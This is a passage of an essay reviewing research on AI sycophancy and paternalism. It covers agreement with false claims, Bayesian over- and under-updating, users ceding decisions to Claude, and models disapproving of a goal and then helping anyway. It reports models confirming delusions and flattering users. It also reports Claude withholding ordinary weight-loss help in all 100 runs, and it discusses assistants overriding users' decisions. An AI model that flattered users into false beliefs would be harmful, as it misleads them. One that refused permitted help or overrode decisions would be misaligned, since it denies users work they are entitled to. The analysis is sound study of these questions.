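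The important result for the single scale is that false and true agreement could be changed separately. But the main experiment added false agreement and removed true agreement, while a developer wants to remove false agreement from a model that has a lot of it. The researchers had kept only questions the models could answer, so the models began with almost no false agreement to remove. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that blunt measures against sycophancy could also suppress correct agreement, but they didn't train any models to test this.

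The separation was also less clear in long conversations in which users built on a false assumption. Pushing Qwen3-30B towards false agreement made it give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, while pushing it towards true agreement hardly affected when it gave in. But both directions increased the number of times it changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. The directions may also partly represent whether the user's claim is true, since the two kinds of agreement differ in this respect. That would still be good news, because a model has to tell true claims from false ones to resist only the false ones.

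### Moving too far and not far enough

It is harder to score whether a user is right when nobody knows the answer. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) checked whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing the answer. They asked models to predict how negotiations would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it would be acceptable in a given country.

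Suppose a model puts the chance of a deal at 50%. It also says that a conciliatory e-mail would arrive 60% of the time if a deal were coming and 30% of the time if not. By Bayes' rule, once the e-mail arrives, the model should put the chance of a deal at

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 67%.

A model that says 80% when asked directly has moved too far, and one that says 55% hasn't moved far enough. Now the user adds that she believes there will be a deal, and the model raises its estimate by five points. Its error grows from 13 points to 18 in the first case and shrinks from 12 to 7 in the second. A model can therefore be both sycophantic and too stubborn, with one fault partly hiding the other.

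The user's opinion shifted some models much more than others. From a starting point of 50%, the average shift would take Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 54% and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to about 76%. Atwell and colleagues also measured the shift when the opinion came from a named stranger, because anyone's opinion can be evidence. GPT-4o mini made most of its shift for the stranger too, which suggests that it treated opinions in general as informative and deferred only slightly more to the user.

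When GPT-4o mini had already moved too far, the user's opinion increased its error by 9.7 percentage points. When it hadn't moved far enough, the opinion reduced its error by 10.4 points, and over all cases the two effects nearly cancelled out. The increase is a matter of arithmetic, since pushing an estimate further past the right answer always makes it worse. The reduction is more informative, because a strong enough push could have carried the model past the right answer. It means that a developer who removed the deference but left the stubbornness would make many of this model's estimates worse, and to that extent the worry about a trade-off is justified.

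Atwell and colleagues' remedy was to train the model on consistent estimates. In one version, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on 600 of its most consistent answers. Before training, a stranger's opinion would have moved an estimate of 50% to about 49%, and the user's opinion would have moved it to 76%. After training, the figures were about 66% and 68%. The model had almost stopped favouring the user, but other people's opinions now swayed it much more.

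The standard is also flawed as a measure of stubbornness. Atwell and colleagues calculated the right estimate from the other evidence alone, giving no weight to the user's opinion. If the user had spent the morning with the other side's lawyers, a good adviser would move towards her view, but the measure would count some of that movement as error. It also can't detect a model that starts from an unreasonable estimate and updates it correctly.

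### Users who ask for orders

In the cases so far, the user has had an opinion and the model has given it too much or too little weight, but some people would rather not have an opinion at all. Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 tests of sycophancy, has since studied such people in real conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, which the researchers did not read. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to false beliefs, to moral judgments that weren't really hers, or to actions that didn't reflect her values.

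Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 in the sample. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 cases a day. Moderate and severe cases together appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

Users seldom pushed back in these conversations, and in many of them the user had asked Claude to take over. Some users asked what to say to a romantic partner, received a complete message with instructions such as "wait three or four hours", sent it, and came back for the next one. Others asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted the answer. A few addressed Claude as "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions.

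Pandering and paternalism can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and tells an assistant to decide what she should do. If it tells her to break off contact, it hasn't overridden her, because she asked it to decide. But it has substituted its judgment for hers on a matter of her own values, which is what people usually fear from a paternalist. The answer is pandering only if the assistant had reason to think that telling her what to do was bad for her and did it to please her. If the assistant instead refuses and asks what she wants from her relationship with her sister, it respects her judgment by setting aside her request. Refusing for her own good is paternalism, even if the good is her independence.

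This is difficult because she has two wishes, one about her sister and one about who should decide. Rehfeld separated a representative's aims from the source of his judgment for much the same reason. A trustee is still a trustee even if voters have begged him to decide for them. Her request makes his position more legitimate, but it can't make him a good judge of her family. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and ask whether it leads a person to hold false beliefs or act in ways she wouldn't endorse.

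In about 50 conversations, users who had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached later disowned what they had done, saying things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Clear evidence of such actions appeared in 0.018% of all conversations, and clear evidence that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, since someone whose relationship has just ended may not go back to tell the chatbot.

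User ratings show why training on approval would not fix this. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had visibly acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it, but above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. As Maskin and Tirole's model would lead one to expect, users marked Claude down once they had learned that its help had gone wrong, but rated it favorably if they never found out.

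Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to tempt Claude into taking over and had the preference model choose among up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of taking over. The preference model was therefore less of a problem than the thumbs-up ratings suggested, but it didn't stop Claude from taking over.

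The study has serious limits. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and it covers only Claude. It also analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't distinguish someone who consulted three friends afterward from someone who consulted nobody. The automatic classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard when severity has only four levels. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Most importantly, the researchers couldn't see what would have happened if Claude had declined to decide.

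### Disapproval followed by help

An assistant can also tell a user that she is wrong to want something and then help her get it. For *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) wrote three short scripts in which a distressed user says that she felt like she was dying today and that people treat her as past her prime at thirty. In each script, the user then asks for something she hopes will make people respect her: a luxury item, somewhere to meet a famous partner, or a way to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and surgery. Lee ran each script 100 times on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 in March 2026.

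Each reply got one score for whether it told the user that the thing she wanted wouldn't solve her problem, and another for whether it helped her pursue it as a way of gaining status. On average, Claude told her so in 93% of replies and helped in none. GPT-5.4 told her so in 94% and helped in 91%, while Grok told her so in 96% and helped in 99%. GPT-5.4 and Grok did both in most of their replies. Grok, for example, told her that a bag wouldn't make her impressive and then listed its top picks.

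Lee uses the term "adaptive capitulation" for cases where a model sympathises with the user about an unfair world, then uses that sympathy to justify helping. It differs from ordinary sycophancy because the model openly disagrees with the user. Lee worries that such a user will keep the shopping advice and ignore the rest. The worry is reasonable, but no real users took part in the study.

But an adviser who is frank and leaves the decision to the user would also tell her that a purchase is unlikely to make her happy, and then help her choose it. Lee's scores can't distinguish this from capitulation, because they count any help towards the status she is seeking as a fault. The content of the replies is a better guide. GPT-5.4's suggestion that she buy a bag only if she could afford it was close to frank advice. Grok's remark that people look down on "excuses, not scales" was not, because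 it endorsed the belief that was hurting her.

Claude's replies are open to the opposite objection. The user asked an ordinary question, how to lose weight, and Claude gave her no practical help in any of 100 attempts. In the luxury script it answered with an average of four questions about her life. Someone who says she felt like she was dying should be asked a question or two before being given a shopping list. Even so, withholding all the information fits poorly with the importance Anthropic's constitution gives to a user's autonomy. Lee also counts the loss of autonomy as a drawback of Claude's approach.

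Lee's 900 sessions repeated identical scripts at a setting that minimizes random variation, so the evidence is closer to three cases than to 900. GPT-5.4's replies to the luxury script still varied. It disapproved and helped in 60, only disapproved in 26, and only helped in 14. A user who asked again could have run into either failure or received something like good advice.

Lee proposes a middle course in which the assistant helps the user without arguing against her goal, but adds one cue inviting her to see her problem differently. In the luxury case, it might ask which bag she would like if nobody else would see it. Lee presents this as a design principle and hasn't tested it.

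### Which studies measure both

Pandering and override can vary separately only if someone measures them separately. The table shows how far each study did so.

| Study | Giving way too much | Giving way too little |
|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal | Accepting bad arguments | Rejecting good arguments |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeing with false beliefs | Not measured; users stated no true beliefs |
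| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agreeing with false claims | Failing to agree with true claims |
| Atwell and colleagues | Moving further than the evidence supports | Moving less than the evidence supports |
| Sharma and colleagues | Confirming false beliefs, giving orders on request | Not measured |
| Lee | Helping with an ill-advised aim | Withholding help, without a test of whether the help was harmful |

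Three of these studies score both kinds of mistake in the same model, and all three concern what the model believes or says. Together they give fairly strong evidence that, on matters of fact and probability, training can reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, as long as it accounts for both. They give much less evidence about override itself, in which an assistant declines to do what a person has decided. Lee comes closest to measuring override, but uses only three scripts and does not separately score help that a model should have given.

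The four middle positions are largely untested by this standard. Lee's experiment comes closest to testing a model that gives frank advice and then leaves the choice to the user, but it scores that behaviour as a failure. Researchers have trained models on written principles that call for frankness, but they measured the effect with questions that have known answers. No published experiment appears to count both failures while comparing models that divide decisions by subject, ask before departing from an instruction, or hold users to permission given in advance.

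Such an experiment would have to score what an assistant says separately from what it does. In the café case, one score would record whether it told the man about the 80 cups a day when he was hoping to hear 150. The other would record whether it made the payment once he understood the figures and decided to go ahead. A pandering assistant would fail on the advice, a paternalistic one would fail on the payment, and one that hid the accounts and then blocked the transfer would fail on both. In some cases, the user would need to know something the assistant doesn't, such as a new contract with the office next door, so that an assistant couldn't score well just by being pessimistic. Researchers could then run the same cases on one model before and after its developer trained it to flatter people less.
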